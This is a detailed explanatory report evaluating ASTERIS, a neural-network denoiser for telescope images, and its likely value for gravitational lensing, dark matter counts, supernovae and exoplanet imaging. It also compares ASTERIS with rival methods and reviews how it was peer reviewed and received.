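Mass bends light. If a distant galaxy lies almost exactly behind a nearer one, the nearer galaxy acts as a lens, and we see the distant galaxy as arcs or a full ring. A heavier lens makes a wider ring. For a round lens directly in front of its source,

M = (c² / 4G) · θ² · (D_L · D_S / D_LS).

Here M is the mass inside the ring, θ is the ring's angular radius in radians, c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. D_L is the distance from us to the lens, D_S is the distance from us to the source and D_LS is the distance from the lens to the source. All the mass inside the ring bends light, whether or not it emits any. Astronomers estimate the mass of the stars and gas from their light and attribute the rest to dark matter.

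*Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration* (Scott, 2026) reports a typical ring radius of 0.85 arcseconds and a typical lens redshift of 0.68. For a source at z = 2, the formula gives a mass of about 240 billion Suns. Because the mass is proportional to the square of the radius, a one-pixel (0.04-arcsecond) error in the radius would change the mass by nearly 10%.

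The only lensing result in the *Science* paper is the faint arc in the GLIMPSE field. When Guo's team compared images of the arc with the 168-exposure image, the structural similarity was 0.59 for the ordinary eight-exposure stack and 0.81 for ASTERIS. This score measures how closely two images match, patch by patch, in average brightness, contrast, and the positions of bright and dark pixels. Guo uses it to judge how suitable an image is for studying galaxy shapes.

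Less noise would be enough to explain the higher score. Suppose that the deep image is perfect and the shallow one differs from it only by random noise of size n, while the arc's real brightness varies by s. The score is then roughly

1 / (1 + n² / 2s²).

Raising the score from 0.59 to 0.81 requires the noise to fall by a factor of 1.7. That is a useful improvement, but it doesn't show that ASTERIS put the arc's edges in the right place. The team also calculated the score only inside a 3σ contour, so a false extension beyond the contour, or a faint second image of the same galaxy, would not have affected the score.

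A mass model needs accurate positions for the arc and any other images of the same galaxy, and redshifts for both the source and the lens. After removing the lens's own light, astronomers try many arrangements of mass, predict the image each would produce, and compare it with the real one pixel by pixel, dividing each difference by that pixel's error. Nobody has published such errors for ASTERIS images. If the errors were too small, the model would exclude arrangements of mass that the data actually allow. It is safer to find an arc in the denoised image and model it in the original exposures, where Yu and colleagues measured theirs.

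This is especially important for small clumps of dark matter, which can slightly shift or brighten one part of an arc. *Dark Matter Constraints from Small-Scale Cosmic Structure* (Nadler, Rogers and Drlica-Wagner, 2026) counts strong lensing among the established ways to look for such clumps. A network favours shapes that were common in training, so it might smooth away an unusual detail such as a kink in an arc.

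ASTERIS looks more promising for finding lenses. Scott lists 15,072 likely lenses from Euclid's first 2,000 square degrees, and another 9,010 "possible" ones. Five machine-learning models, about 7,000 volunteers and 67 experts helped sort them. A deeper image might settle some doubtful cases by showing that an arc continues around the lens, or that a matching image lies on the other side. The four-exposure version of ASTERIS would suit this search once the team had trained it on Euclid data.

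A few lenses could also help with dark energy. Scott's catalogue includes 84 candidates in which one galaxy lenses two others at different distances. The ratio of the two ring sizes depends on the distances, and therefore on how the universe has expanded, while the mass of the lens largely cancels out. With only 84 candidates, each new one is valuable. The second arc is often faint, so a search with ASTERIS might well find more, but astronomers would still need redshifts for all three galaxies in each.

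### Weak lensing: tiny distortions in many galaxies

Most distant galaxies have no massive object directly in front of them, and the matter along the way stretches their images by only about 1%. Astronomers can't detect this stretch in a single galaxy, because galaxies are naturally elongated by much more than that and, as *Machine-learning applications for weak-lensing cosmology* (2026) notes, astronomers never observe their undistorted shapes. They therefore average the shapes of many galaxies. The natural elongations point in random directions and mostly cancel, while the stretch, or shear, remains because galaxies in the same part of the sky share it.

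If natural ellipticities scatter by 0.3, the average of N galaxies has a random error of 0.3/√N. Measuring a shear of 0.01 to within a tenth of its value then takes 90,000 galaxies. Images around a concentration of mass tend to stretch along circles centred on it, which lets astronomers map the mass, including dark matter. They can also group the galaxies by distance to see how quickly matter gathered into clumps. Dark energy speeds up the expansion of the universe and slows this gathering, so the history of the clumps constrains dark energy.

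A systematic error doesn't shrink as the number of galaxies grows. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026), which presents a catalogue of galaxy shapes from a survey of the northern sky, uses the standard description:

observed shear = (1 + m) · true shear + c.

The multiplicative bias m makes every distortion too strong or too weak by the same proportion. The additive bias c makes a distortion appear where there is none. Both can occur without denoising. The UNIONS team found a small additive bias that it couldn't explain, and subtracted it.

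Euclid's measurements have to become more accurate as the survey grows. The table gives the largest acceptable uncertainty in each bias, according to *Euclid* (2026), which describes an early shape catalogue from the telescope.

| Euclid data release | Uncertainty in m | Uncertainty in c |
|---|---|---|
| Quick release | 0.03 | 0.0045 |
| First | 0.0057 | 0.00086 |
| Second | 0.0039 | 0.00058 |
| Third | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

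To meet the final limit on m, astronomers must know the strength of the average distortion to within 0.2%. *Optimizing the Roman Space Telescope High-Latitude Wide Area Survey* (2026) gives a figure of 0.3% for Rubin's survey. Errors of about 1% are acceptable in studies of single galaxy clusters, so ASTERIS would be easier to try there.

Euclid's mission requirements also limit the uncertainty in the blur to 0.0002 for its ellipticity and 0.1% for the square of its size (Schirmer, Paterson and colleagues, 2026, *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)*). The same paper gives a limit on c of 0.0005, slightly looser than the one in the table. The Euclid team has not yet met the blur requirements with ordinary images. A change of a few tenths of a degree in the plate that carries the main mirror and the instruments measurably alters the blur. The first survey-wide shear measurements are due in June 2027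 (Aussel, 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*).

The ASTERIS blur test averaged brightness in rings, so it can't show whether the program meets such a standard. Suppose ASTERIS made a round point of light 0.5% wider in one direction and 0.5% narrower in the other. Its ellipticity, the difference between the long and short axes divided by their sum, would be 0.005, or 25 times Euclid's limit. Yet the ring averages would change by only a few parts in 100,000 near the centre. *Blending effects on shear measurement synergy between Euclid-like and LSST-like surveys* (2025) confirms that a blur with a preferred direction produces an additive bias. If ASTERIS did this across the whole sky, astronomers would see a distortion that dark matter hadn't caused.

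Measuring the blur more carefully would not be enough either, because astronomers measure it from stars and then correct the galaxies for it, assuming the telescope blurs both alike. Euclid's calibration uses stars between magnitudes 17.5 and 21. In ASTERIS, the bright pixels of such stars would bypass the network, but most faint galaxies would go through it. For example, a galaxy with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 in a stack of four exposures has a ratio of 5 in each one. If its light is spread evenly over a dozen pixels, each pixel has a signal of only 1.4σ, well below the 3σ threshold. The network could therefore distort the galaxies without the distortion showing in the stars.

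ASTERIS could also bias the selection of galaxies. If it detects faint galaxies more easily when lensing has stretched them in a certain direction, the average measured shape will be wrong even if each measurement is right. *Euclid preparation. Refining input galaxy shape distributions for shear calibration simulations* (2026) treats this "detection bias" separately from errors in measuring shapes. In one of its tests, a shift in the galaxies' average ellipticity strongly changed the detection bias but hardly affected the measurement bias.

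A proper test would add a known distortion, or shear, to simulated images and check whether astronomers can recover it after ASTERIS has processed them. *Edges In Coadded Images* (2025) tests ordinary stacking this way, with a shear of 0.02 applied to every galaxy. The bias exceeded Rubin's requirement only when the blur varied greatly between exposures and an extreme share of galaxies lay across the edges of exposures. *D4CNN×AnaCal* (2026) similarly tests a neural network that measures shear. It found no significant bias for isolated galaxies in simulations that varied the noise and the size and ellipticity of the blur. Machine learning can therefore be accurate enough for weak lensing if its developers design and calibrate it for that purpose.

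To measure m to within 0.002 with a shear of 0.02, the test must determine the average shear to within 0.00004. That would take about 56 million galaxies with natural ellipticities of 0.3. Simulating each galaxy a second time, rotated by 90 degrees before the shear is applied, would greatly reduce this number because the natural shapes cancel. The Tsinghua team should include faint galaxies in particular, since *Blending effects on shear measurement synergy between Euclid-like and LSST-like surveys* finds that the multiplicative bias grows rapidly as galaxies get fainter.

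ASTERIS might still help weak-lensing studies even if no one measures galaxy shapes in its images. Galaxies too faint to detect can overlap brighter ones and change their apparent shapes. *Controlling weak-lensing shear biases from undetected galaxies* (2025) uses simulations to study how large this effect is in a survey like Euclid. To correct for it, astronomers need to know how many faint galaxies there are and what they look like. ASTERIS could extend those counts to fainter galaxies, though Euclid's deep fields will already reach at least two magnitudes deeper than its wide survey.

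Other researchers have applied denoising later, to maps of mass calculated from galaxy shapes. The noise in these maps comes mainly from natural variation in the shapes, which ASTERIS can't remove because the shapes are real. Aoyama (2025), in *Denoising weak lensing mass maps with diffusion model and generative adversarial network*, compares two kinds of image-generating network on simulated observations. A diffusion model, which builds up an image by removing noise in many small steps, trained more stably and recovered the statistics of the true maps more accurately than a generative adversarial network, which is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. *Machine-learning applications for weak-lensing cosmology* also describes tests on data from Subaru's wide-field camera, in which a generative adversarial network recovered small galaxy clusters that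 the noise had hidden.

These programs learn from simulated universes, where the true mass is known. But a network trained on simulations that assume one theory of dark matter may make real maps look too much like that theory. ASTERIS avoids this risk because it learns from real exposures.

### Faint galaxies and the nature of dark matter

Counting faint galaxies is the closest link between dark matter and what the ASTERIS team has already done. Galaxies form inside clumps of dark matter called halos. In the standard theory, dark matter is "cold", meaning that its particles moved slowly in the early universe, so even small halos could form. "Warm" particles would have been lighter and faster, and would have streamed out of small clumps before gravity could hold the clumps together. A universe with warm dark matter would therefore have fewer small halos and fewer faint galaxies.

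*A GLIMPSE of Dark Matter* (Muñoz, Chisholm and colleagues, 2026) used this to set a limit from ordinary images taken by GLIMPSE, the same Webb programme on which Guo's team tested ASTERIS. A galaxy cluster magnifies the objects behind it, which let the researchers count galaxies down to an absolute magnitude of about −12. They combined these counts with data from Hubble and Subaru at redshifts of about 4 to 8. The number of galaxies kept rising towards the faint end, as expected if dark matter is cold. If dark matter is warm, its particles must therefore have a mass above 3.2 kiloelectronvolts, about 1/160 of an electron's mass, at 95% confidence.

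The main difficulty is that halos can exist without forming visible stars. Exploding stars and ultraviolet radiation can drive gas out of small halos, so a shortage of faint galaxies need not mean a shortage of halos. Muñoz's team allowed for this by letting star formation switch off below a certain halo mass, which they fitted to the data. They also repeated their general measurement of how strongly dark matter clumps, this time excluding galaxies fainter than magnitude −14, and the result hardly changed.

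ASTERIS could in principle extend these counts, but false candidates would make the minimum mass for the dark matter particle too high. Suppose cold dark matter predicts 20 galaxies in the faintest group and a warm model predicts 12. If there are really 12 and the search adds 8 false ones, the total of 20 would appear to rule out the warm model. If ASTERIS instead erased real galaxies and the team didn't correct for it, the low count would be false evidence for warm dark matter. Either error could be large, because the correction for low completeness multiplies the faintest counts.

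The candidates from the team's search for early galaxies are also not ideal for this. The faintest are about magnitude −16, 40 times as bright as a galaxy at −12, and all have estimated redshifts of about 9 or more. Muñoz and colleagues left out that period because its galaxies may need new assumptions about how stars form. For example, *Starlight from JWST* (2025) finds a sharp rise in the brightness of galaxies at around z = 10, which unusually massive early stars could explain. The study's limit on the mass of a warm dark matter particle is 1.5 kiloelectronvolts, weaker than the one from GLIMPSE. If astronomers understand these stars better, early galaxies could become a stronger test, because warm dark matter suppresses small halos more at higher redshifts.

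A better first project would be to run ASTERIS on the GLIMPSE images and count galaxies at redshifts of 4 to 8. The team could then calculate the limit twice, with and without the galaxies that appear only in the denoised images. Even if this worked, it would probably improve the limit only modestly, because much of the uncertainty at the faint end comes from the model of the cluster's magnification and the small area of sky, which denoising would not improve. Muñoz's team notes that studies of the nearer universe already give limits of about 6 kiloelectronvolts individually and 10 in combination. Counts of early galaxies are therefore valuable mainly as an independent check.

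### Supernovae as distance markers

A type Ia supernova is an exploding white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun. Their peak brightnesses are nearly the same once astronomers correct for how quickly the supernovae fade. Light weakens with the square of distance, so a supernova that looks four times fainter than another is twice as far away. Astronomers compare these distances with redshifts to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times. They used this method in 1998 to discover that the expansion is accelerating.

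Supernovae change over days and weeks, but ASTERIS relies on the sky staying the same from one exposure to the next. Suppose eight exposures on different nights record a supernova's brightness as 0, 0, 0, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If ASTERIS takes the median of all eight, as it does for bright pixels, the result is 3. An astronomer who took this for the peak would place the supernova 1.8 times too far away. If the supernova appeared in only three of the eight exposures, the median would be zero and the supernova would be missing from the result.

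The problem mostly disappears if the telescope takes all eight exposures in one visit. The eight Webb exposures in the GLIMPSE test total less than two hours, during which a type Ia supernova hardly changes. An astronomer could clean each visit separately and follow the supernova from one visit to the next. But large surveys rarely take eight exposures in one visit. If Rubin divides about 800 exposures of a field equally among six filters over ten years, eight exposures in one filter will span about six months on average.

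ASTERIS could instead clean the reference image. Astronomers usually find supernovae by subtracting this older image of a field from a new one, which leaves only what has changed. The reference image can combine many exposures from before the explosion, which suits ASTERIS. The benefit would be small, however, because a deep reference image adds little noise. If it combines 50 exposures and the new image is a single exposure, the noise after subtraction is √(1 + 1/50), or about 1.01, times that of the new exposure alone, so even a perfect reference image would reduce the noise by only about 1%.

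Measuring dark energy also requires very accurate brightness measurements. A 2% error in brightness gives a 1% error in distance, and an error that grows for fainter supernovae would look like a change in the expansion of the universe. Guo's team found no systematic error in the brightness of its artificial sources, but those were isolated points on blank sky. Most supernovae appear against the uneven light of a galaxy, so the team would need to add artificial supernovae to images of real galaxies, vary their brightness from visit to visit, and check that ASTERIS preserves the changes.

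## Could ASTERIS help in the search for exoplanets?

ASTERIS is no use for finding planets by the dimming of their stars, and it would need major changes before it could help astronomers photograph planets close to their stars. It is better suited to finding faint objects of planetary mass that drift through space alone.

The list of future uses printed in The Star ends with exoplanets. ARY News' *New Chinese AI model captures deepest ever views of the universe* predicts that ASTERIS will speed up the search for them. The astronomy department at Tsinghua University doesn't mention them in its announcement. The *Science* paper reports no exoplanet test, and the team doesn't seem to have published one since. The paper's Webb data are deep images of distant galaxies, and none come from a coronagraph, the mask that blocks a star's light when astronomers look for planets beside it.

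### Transits and other indirect methods

Astronomers have found most known exoplanets by watching for transits. A planet that crosses in front of its star blocks a share of the light equal to

(planet's radius / star's radius)².

Jupiter's radius is about a tenth of the Sun's, so a Jupiter-sized planet passing in front of a Sun-like star dims it by about 1%. A planet with Earth's size and orbit dims it by only about 0.01%, for at most 13 hours, once a year. *Transit Searches for Habitable-Zone Exoplanets with Artificial Intelligence* (Cowing, 2026) describes the search for Earth-sized planets at temperatures suitable for life as a hunt for a few very shallow dips in brightness.

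The star in such a search is bright, so its pixels exceed the 3σ threshold and bypass the network. ASTERIS instead takes the median of each pixel's eight readings. If the noise follows a bell curve, that median has about 16% more random error than the mean, so ASTERIS would measure the star slightly less precisely than an ordinary stack would.

Merging the exposures also removes information about when the star's brightness changed. If a Jupiter-sized planet passes in front of the star during only three of eight exposures, the median doesn't show the dip. An astronomer could process the exposures in successive groups of eight and compare the groups, but the network still wouldn't help measure the star's brightness.

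The main obstacle is noise in the star's own light. Its photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons fluctuates by about √N. To detect a dip of 0.01% at 5σ, the fluctuation must be no more than 0.002% of the total, which takes 2.5 billion photons. The faint background that ASTERIS cleans adds little noise by comparison.

ASTERIS is no better matched to two other methods of finding planets. One looks for shifts in the lines of a star's spectrum as a planet pulls the star back and forth, but the team has published no test on spectra. In the other, microlensing, the gravity of a star and its planet briefly brightens a more distant star, and the planet's part of the signal may last only hours. As with supernovae, ASTERIS could clean the older reference image but would tend to erase the change in brightness.

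### Direct imaging and leftover starlight

Direct imaging looks like a more natural use because it involves finding a faint point of light. The difficulty is the contrast, or brightness ratio, between the planet and its star. *A New Statistical Model of Star Speckles* (Bodrito, Flasseur and colleagues, 2025) puts giant planets at 100,000 to a million times fainter than their stars in the infrared, or 12.5 to 15 magnitudes. An Earth beside a Sun-like star would be about ten billion times fainter in visible light, or 25 magnitudes.

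A coronagraph blocks much of the starlight, and telescopes on the ground also use a flexible mirror to correct for the atmosphere. Some starlight still leaks through and forms speckles, small bright spots that can look like planets. According to Bodrito and colleagues, this leftover light is about 1,000 times brighter than the planet. Some speckles change as the air moves, but others come from tiny imperfections in the optics and persist from one exposure to the next. *Towards Autodifferentiable Point Spread Function Modelling for the VLT/ERIS Vortex Coronagraph* (2026) explains that these persistent speckles create a noise floor, which keeps observations well short of the limit set by the random arrival of photons.

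Persistent speckles don't meet the requirement that noise differ between exposures. If a speckle adds 6 units at the same place in every exposure, the network learns to remove the random flicker around that value and keep the speckle. The image would look cleaner, but the speckle would be even easier to mistake for a planet.

Astronomers separate a planet from the speckles by making them move differently. On the ground, they let the field of view rotate around the star as the Earth turns, while the optics stay fixed. The speckles stay in place while a planet moves along an arc. A program estimates the speckle pattern from the whole sequence, subtracts it from each exposure, rotates the exposures to align north, and averages them.

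This works less well near the star, where a planet moves a shorter distance. During a rotation of 30 degrees, a planet 1 arcsecond from its star moves by about 0.5 arcseconds, but one at 0.1 arcseconds moves by only 0.05. That is about half the width of the blur at 3.8 micrometres on the Very Large Telescope (VLT), a group of 8.2-metre telescopes in Chile. The planet's images overlap from one exposure to the next, so the program subtracts part of the planet's light as if it were a speckle. Bonse, Gebhard and colleagues (2024), in *Use the 4S (Signal-Safe Speckle Subtraction)*, report that the most common method, principal component analysis (PCA), can remove more than 95% of a planet's light close to the star. PCA finds the patterns that vary most between exposures and subtracts them.

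ASTERIS aligns exposures on the sky, which would keep the planet in place while the speckles move. That helps, but Webb can't rotate far. *The Dyn-Atmo Survey* (2026) describes mid-infrared observations at two angles 10 degrees apart. With eight exposures, four at each angle, a speckle of 6 units would fall on one patch of sky in the first four and on another patch in the other four. The average would then contain two false sources of 3 units each. If the training targets have the same mix of angles, they also contain both false sources, and the network learns to keep them.

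Astronomers using Webb therefore also photograph a reference star and subtract its speckles. The Dyn-Atmo observations used reference stars and the two angles to detect a faint companion of the star GJ 758 at 20σ, 48σ and 7σ in three filters, with a total exposure of 18 to 28 minutes. A conventional method can therefore work well on short observations if it has a good model of the starlight.

The 3σ threshold would cause a separate problem. ASTERIS calculates one σ for the whole set of images, but the noise is much stronger near the star, where astronomers most need help. If the noise is ten times stronger there, the threshold is only 0.3 times the local noise, and about 38% of the pixels in that region would exceed it by chance and bypass the network.

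### What Webb can already detect

Webb has recently imaged planets far less massive than those earlier telescopes could image. *Evidence for a sub-jovian planet in the young TWA7 disk* (2025) reported one around the young star TWA 7. According to *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope Mission White Paper I* (2026), the planet has about the mass of Saturn, and NASA's archive now lists it as confirmed. Webb found it with a coronagraph on its mid-infrared instrument, MIRI.

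MIRI can also find colder planets without a coronagraph. *NIRCam yells at cloud* (2025) uses images of nearby red dwarfs to show that Webb can detect planets colder than Saturn, below 95 kelvin, around stars within about 10 light years. The contrast between planet and star is manageable at the wavelength used, 21 micrometres. If both radiate as blackbodies, a Saturn-sized planet at 95 kelvin is roughly 30,000 times fainter there than a 3,000-kelvin red dwarf with a fifth of the Sun's radius. At 4.4 micrometres, in the range of Webb's near-infrared camera, the same planet emits almost no thermal radiation.

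ASTERIS would need a new model for MIRI, and even a well-trained one might add little. *A Binary Flux Calibrator Reveals the Scientific Potential of Short-integration JWST MIRI* (Bowens-Rubin, Limbach and colleagues, 2026) argues that short MIRI exposures can already detect planets smaller than Jupiter. Where starlight rather than background limits detection, subtracting the starlight more accurately helps more than reducing background noise.

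### Programs built for planet imaging

Other researchers have built machine-learning programs specifically for speckles. One of them, 4S, shows particularly well what ASTERIS lacks. Bonse and colleagues train it to reduce

(1/N) Σ ‖rₜ − r̄‖²,

where N is the number of exposures, rₜ is what remains of exposure t after 4S has subtracted its estimate of the speckles and aligned the result on the sky, and r̄ is the average of all the remainders. A planet has nearly the same brightness at the same place in every remainder, so it cancels out of this penalty. A speckle that moves or flickers does not, so 4S gains by removing speckles and gains nothing by removing the planet.

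4S also estimates the speckle at each pixel without using that pixel or its close neighbours. Speckles often come in matching pairs on opposite sides of the star, so a bright spot on the left helps predict one on the right. A planet has no matching spot, so 4S is less likely to subtract it.

Bonse's team tested 4S on 11 sets of VLT images, with 945 artificial planets in each. Close to the star, it detected planets up to 1.5 magnitudes fainter than PCA could. It also revealed a real planet, AF Lep b, in 2011 images taken 11 years before its discovery. *Habitable World Discovery and Characterization* (2025), a plan for a future space telescope, gives a more conservative figure for 4S, a gain of about one magnitude very near the star.

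ExoMILD, the program that Bodrito's team developed, learns speckle patterns from 220 earlier VLT observations as well as the one under study. It also uses colour, because the speckle pattern spreads outwards as the wavelength increases while a planet stays in the same place. The table gives average scores for detecting artificial planets around five stars, where 1 means finding every planet with no false detections.

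| Method | Rotation only | Rotation and colour |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.478 | 0.515 |
| PACO, a statistical model of speckles | 0.520 | 0.693 |
| MODEL&CO, an earlier learned method | 0.645 | not available |
| ExoMILD | 0.645 | 0.761 |

The gain comes largely from colour. Without it, ExoMILD only matches the earlier learned method. ExoMILD's advantage over PCA was greatest for a star whose field rotated by just 2 degrees, where it scored 0.744 and PCA scored 0.236. This is encouraging for Webb, which has limited rotation, although the team tested only VLT images. ExoMILD also found the three known planets in images of the star HR 8799, with no false alarms.

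The last step of ExoMILD is a denoiser. A statistical model first accounts for the speckles and maps possible planets, and then a U-Net, the same general type of network as in ASTERIS, cleans the map. *Machine Learning as a Transformative Tool for (Exo-)Planetary Science* (2026) mentions another denoiser in development that learns the speckles directly. ASTERIS would have to compete with these programs, so astronomers would learn little from comparing it with ordinary stacking.

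*Imaging exoplanets below the telescope stability limit* (2026) describes FLIP, a physics-based alternative for Webb. FLIP adjusts a model of the telescope until the model reproduces the starlight in the image. It fits the star's position behind the coronagraph, small errors in the mirrors and the instrument, and the response of each detector pixel. FLIP can therefore predict a persistent speckle from its cause, whereas ASTERIS can only detect that the speckle recurs.

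### Planetary-mass objects far from a star

Some planet-mass objects drift through space without orbiting a star. Many astronomers don't count them as exoplanets, but they suit ASTERIS much better than planets that orbit stars. They are faint, isolated points of infrared light, like the artificial sources that Tsinghua University used to measure the one-magnitude gain.

If an image is one magnitude deeper, an object of a given brightness can be detected 1.58 times farther away. The volume of space within reach grows by the cube of that, or about four times, and so would the number of detectable objects if they were spread evenly. In a young star cluster, where all the objects are at about the same distance, the gain would instead reveal less massive ones. Their luminosity at a given age varies roughly as mass to the power of 2.5, so one magnitude would lower a detection limit of five Jupiter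 masses to about three and a half.

The exposures must be close together in time, because an object 33 light years away that moves sideways at 30 kilometres per second crosses one of the team's 0.04-arcsecond pixels in about 23 days. Young clusters often contain glowing gas, and pixels where the gas is bright enough would bypass the network. Astronomers also need accurate colours to tell a cold nearby object from a distant red galaxy, but ASTERIS improves detection much more than it improves brightness measurements.

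ASTERIS might find fainter planets on very wide orbits once another program has subtracted the starlight. Bodrito and colleagues note that many programs already reach the photon limit far from the star, so speckles matter less there. ASTERIS would also uncover more background galaxies, so astronomers would need a second image, months or years later, to check which points of light move with the star.

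### What would have to change before a test

Detecting transits would effectively require a different program, because the output would have to be a series of brightness measurements instead of one image, and the network would have to process bright stars.

For direct imaging, the simplest change would be to subtract the starlight first, with reference stars or FLIP, and give ASTERIS the resulting images. The team would have to train the network on similar images of many stars, because deep images of galaxies don't contain the patterns left by this subtraction. *The JWST Sub-Jupiters Survey* (2026) examines how a large library of star images from Webb's near-infrared coronagraph affects the search for planets. Such a library could supply much of the training material. The program would also need to calculate σ separately at each distance from the star.

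A more ambitious version would learn the speckles itself. Its training penalty would have to use the rotation of the field, as 4S does, and it would probably need many more than eight exposures. Bonse's team had between 2,400 and 13,000 exposures per star, even after combining them in groups of five. Webb's coronagraph observations contain far fewer, so the network would have to learn from many stars at once.

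The output would need to include a probability of false alarm for each candidate. To measure it, the team could process images of stars with no known planets and count the bright spots that remain. It could then add artificial planets to the original exposures, before any subtraction, and run ASTERIS, PCA and at least one specialised program at the same rate of false alarms. Measuring a detection rate of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 artificial planets at each brightness and distance from the star. TWA 7 would make a good final check, since *Follow-Up Exploration of the TWA 7 Planet-Disk System with JWST NIRCam* (Crotts, Carter and colleagues, 2025) already reports observations of it with the camera ASTERIS was designed for.

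## How did reviewers and other astronomers judge ASTERIS?

At least one reviewer for *Science* thought highly of ASTERIS, and the journal accepted the paper. Comments from named astronomers outside the team are hard to find, and nobody outside Tsinghua seems to have published a test of the program on real telescope images.

### The reviewers' remarks

Xinhua's story in The Star quotes one reviewer calling the paper "a very relevant piece of work" that "can have an important impact across astronomy". The quote begins "Overall, I think", so it probably sums up a longer report that also raised criticisms or asked for changes. The supplementary files listed with the *Science* paper don't include the referees' reports.

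The Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology (2026), a Tsinghua centre, quotes stronger praise in its newsletter: "outstanding work and a powerful tool" that "will have an important impact on astronomy" (translated from Chinese). The newsletter attributes both phrases to 审稿人, which can mean one reviewer or several. The second phrase is so close to Xinhua's that the two are probably the same sentence in Chinese. The first may come from the same reviewer or a different one, so all the published praise could come from one person.

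The remarks are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether they came from an expert on distant galaxies, image processing or neither. They almost certainly reached the press through the authors, who receive the reports and can choose which sentences to release. Dai also directs the centre that published the newsletter. Almost any paper that *Science* accepts must have impressed at least one reviewer, so the quotations add little evidence beyond the acceptance itself.

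### What peer review could and couldn't check

*Science* received the paper on 12 May 2025 and accepted it on 28 January 2026, according to Guo, which left enough time for at least one round of revision. Some of the 21 supplementary figures, such as those on shuffled and duplicated exposures, seem to answer questions a reviewer might ask, though the team may have planned them from the start.

Reviewers judge whether a method is sound, whether the tests support the conclusions and whether the result is important enough for the journal. They rarely run the authors' code or reprocess the telescope data. They also could not have confirmed the new candidate galaxies, because that requires spectra.

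Some mistakes remained after the review. They include the conflicting accounts of the training data and the wrong caption on the Subaru test. Guo also places the excess of faint galaxies over theoretical predictions at absolute magnitudes of about −16 and fainter, where the nearest group has only one candidate. None of these mistakes undermines the one-magnitude gain in depth.

### Comment from outside the team

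The only two people named in Xinhua's story, Cai and Dai, are both corresponding authors. *Sky & Telescope*, the American Astronomical Society's magazine, covered ASTERIS on 3 March 2026 in *AI Reveals New Galaxies in James Webb Space Telescope Images*. Its summary of the article repeats the team's figure of a full magnitude and includes no outside opinion.

This shortage of comment is weak evidence for or against ASTERIS. Astronomers usually respond to a new method by using it or by publishing a paper that disagrees with it, and both take time. Most of Webb's observing time is awarded once a year, so anyone who decided in February 2026 to take spectra of the new candidates may still be waiting for telescope time. Astronomers can test the program without telescope time, however, because the team has released nearly everything they need.

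### What outsiders can check

The Python code is public, and the team has archived the exact version used for the paper, along with the demonstration data, the Subaru images and the trained models for Webb's near-infrared camera and Subaru's MOIRCS. The Webb exposures are in NASA's public archive under five programme numbers. Guo provides a data file with the estimated redshift and absolute magnitude of every candidate galaxy.

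The easiest check would be to repeat the test with artificial sources. At the speed Guo's team reported, four graphics processors could clean all 2,000 test patches in about four minutes, if the time depends only on the area. An outsider would easily have time to try other patches of sky, raise the detection threshold and add a matched filter to the comparison.

A stricter check would be to run the released models on a field the team didn't train on, or to retrain the network without the test fields. Preparing the exposures for retraining would probably take longer than the training itself, since an outsider would have to align them and decide which to reject. The search for early galaxies is harder to reproduce exactly because the team made the final selection by eye.

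### Later use of ASTERIS

The lensed arc that Yu and colleagues reported in June 2026 is the only astronomical discovery since February credited to ASTERIS in a published paper. Five of the seven authors also co-wrote the ASTERIS paper, so the discovery is not an independent test of ASTERIS. One of the other two, Jose Diego, had led the work on the lensing model that the team adapted.

Yu's team combined denoised images from three filters and searched them repeatedly, lowering the detection threshold in steps from 85σ to 1.5σ. They kept a new detection only if it was more than 0.07 arcseconds from all earlier ones, which stopped the program from counting pieces of a bright object as separate sources. The final measurements on the original images gave a redshift of 9.94, with an error of about 0.3.

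This supports using ASTERIS to find objects worth a closer look. But Yu's team describes only this one arc, and doesn't report how many other candidates the search produced or how many were false. At a threshold of 1.5σ, many could be false, and an astronomer planning a search would need to know how many to estimate the time wasted on them.

The star-sensor study also ran ASTERIS on new images, but they were simulated, and the results don't measure how often the program produces a false faint galaxy or loses a real one.

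### FiDeR, a rival without a neural network

In *FiDeR* (November 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues from Purple Mountain Observatory and other Chinese institutions describe a denoiser that needs no training. It works on a single image if the astronomer knows the telescope's point spread function and the background level. It could therefore suit surveys that take too few exposures for ASTERIS, such as Xuntian's wide survey.

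FiDeR first estimates what the sky looked like before the telescope blurred it. It starts with a guess x, blurs the guess with the point spread function to get Hx, and compares this with the observed image y. It then corrects the guess:

new x = x · Hᵀ(y / Hx).

Hᵀ passes each correction back to the pixels the light could have come from. For example, if the telescope recorded 12 counts where the blurred guess has 10, the ratio of 1.2 raises the guess around that pixel. The program repeats this 200 or 1,000 times.

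The result is sharper but still noisy, so FiDeR blurs it again. Wang's team chooses the second blur by putting an artificial star through the same steps and finding the blur that restores its original width. The telescope blurs all light from the sky, while noise can jump from one pixel to the next, so the second blur removes many of the jumps and leaves real sources at about their original width.

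The sharpening step treats bright and faint sources differently, so a second blur that is right for one brightness may be slightly wrong for another. Wang and colleagues measured this with simulated stars of 3,000 and 30,000 counts, making 100 noisy versions of each of 12 fields. The widths of the bright stars hardly changed, but some of the faint ones came out wider by several tenths of a percent. Guo's team has published no comparable figure for ASTERIS.

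In another simulation, Wang's team placed eight stars and eight galaxies in one field and compared FiDeR with six older methods on 200 noisy versions of it. The table gives some results for the lower of two background levels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio measures error over the whole image, and an increase of 20 decibels means the typical error is ten times smaller.

| Method | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Error in the outskirts of sources (counts) | Error in measured brightness |
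|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 32.3 | 3.62 | 0.97% |
| Averaging blocks of 3 by 3 pixels | 39.7 | 1.28 | 1.07% |
| BM3D | 36.2 | 1.39 | 1.04% |
| FiDeR | 46.7 | 0.66 | 0.96% |

FiDeR reduced the typical error per pixel by a factor of about five but barely reduced the error in measured brightness. To measure a source's brightness, astronomers add up its light over many pixels, which already averages out much of the noise that a denoiser would remove. ASTERIS shows much the same pattern, so this may be a general limit on how much denoising can improve brightness measurements.

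FiDeR didn't win on every measure. At the higher background level, BM3D scored 0.959 for structural similarity and FiDeR scored 0.941.

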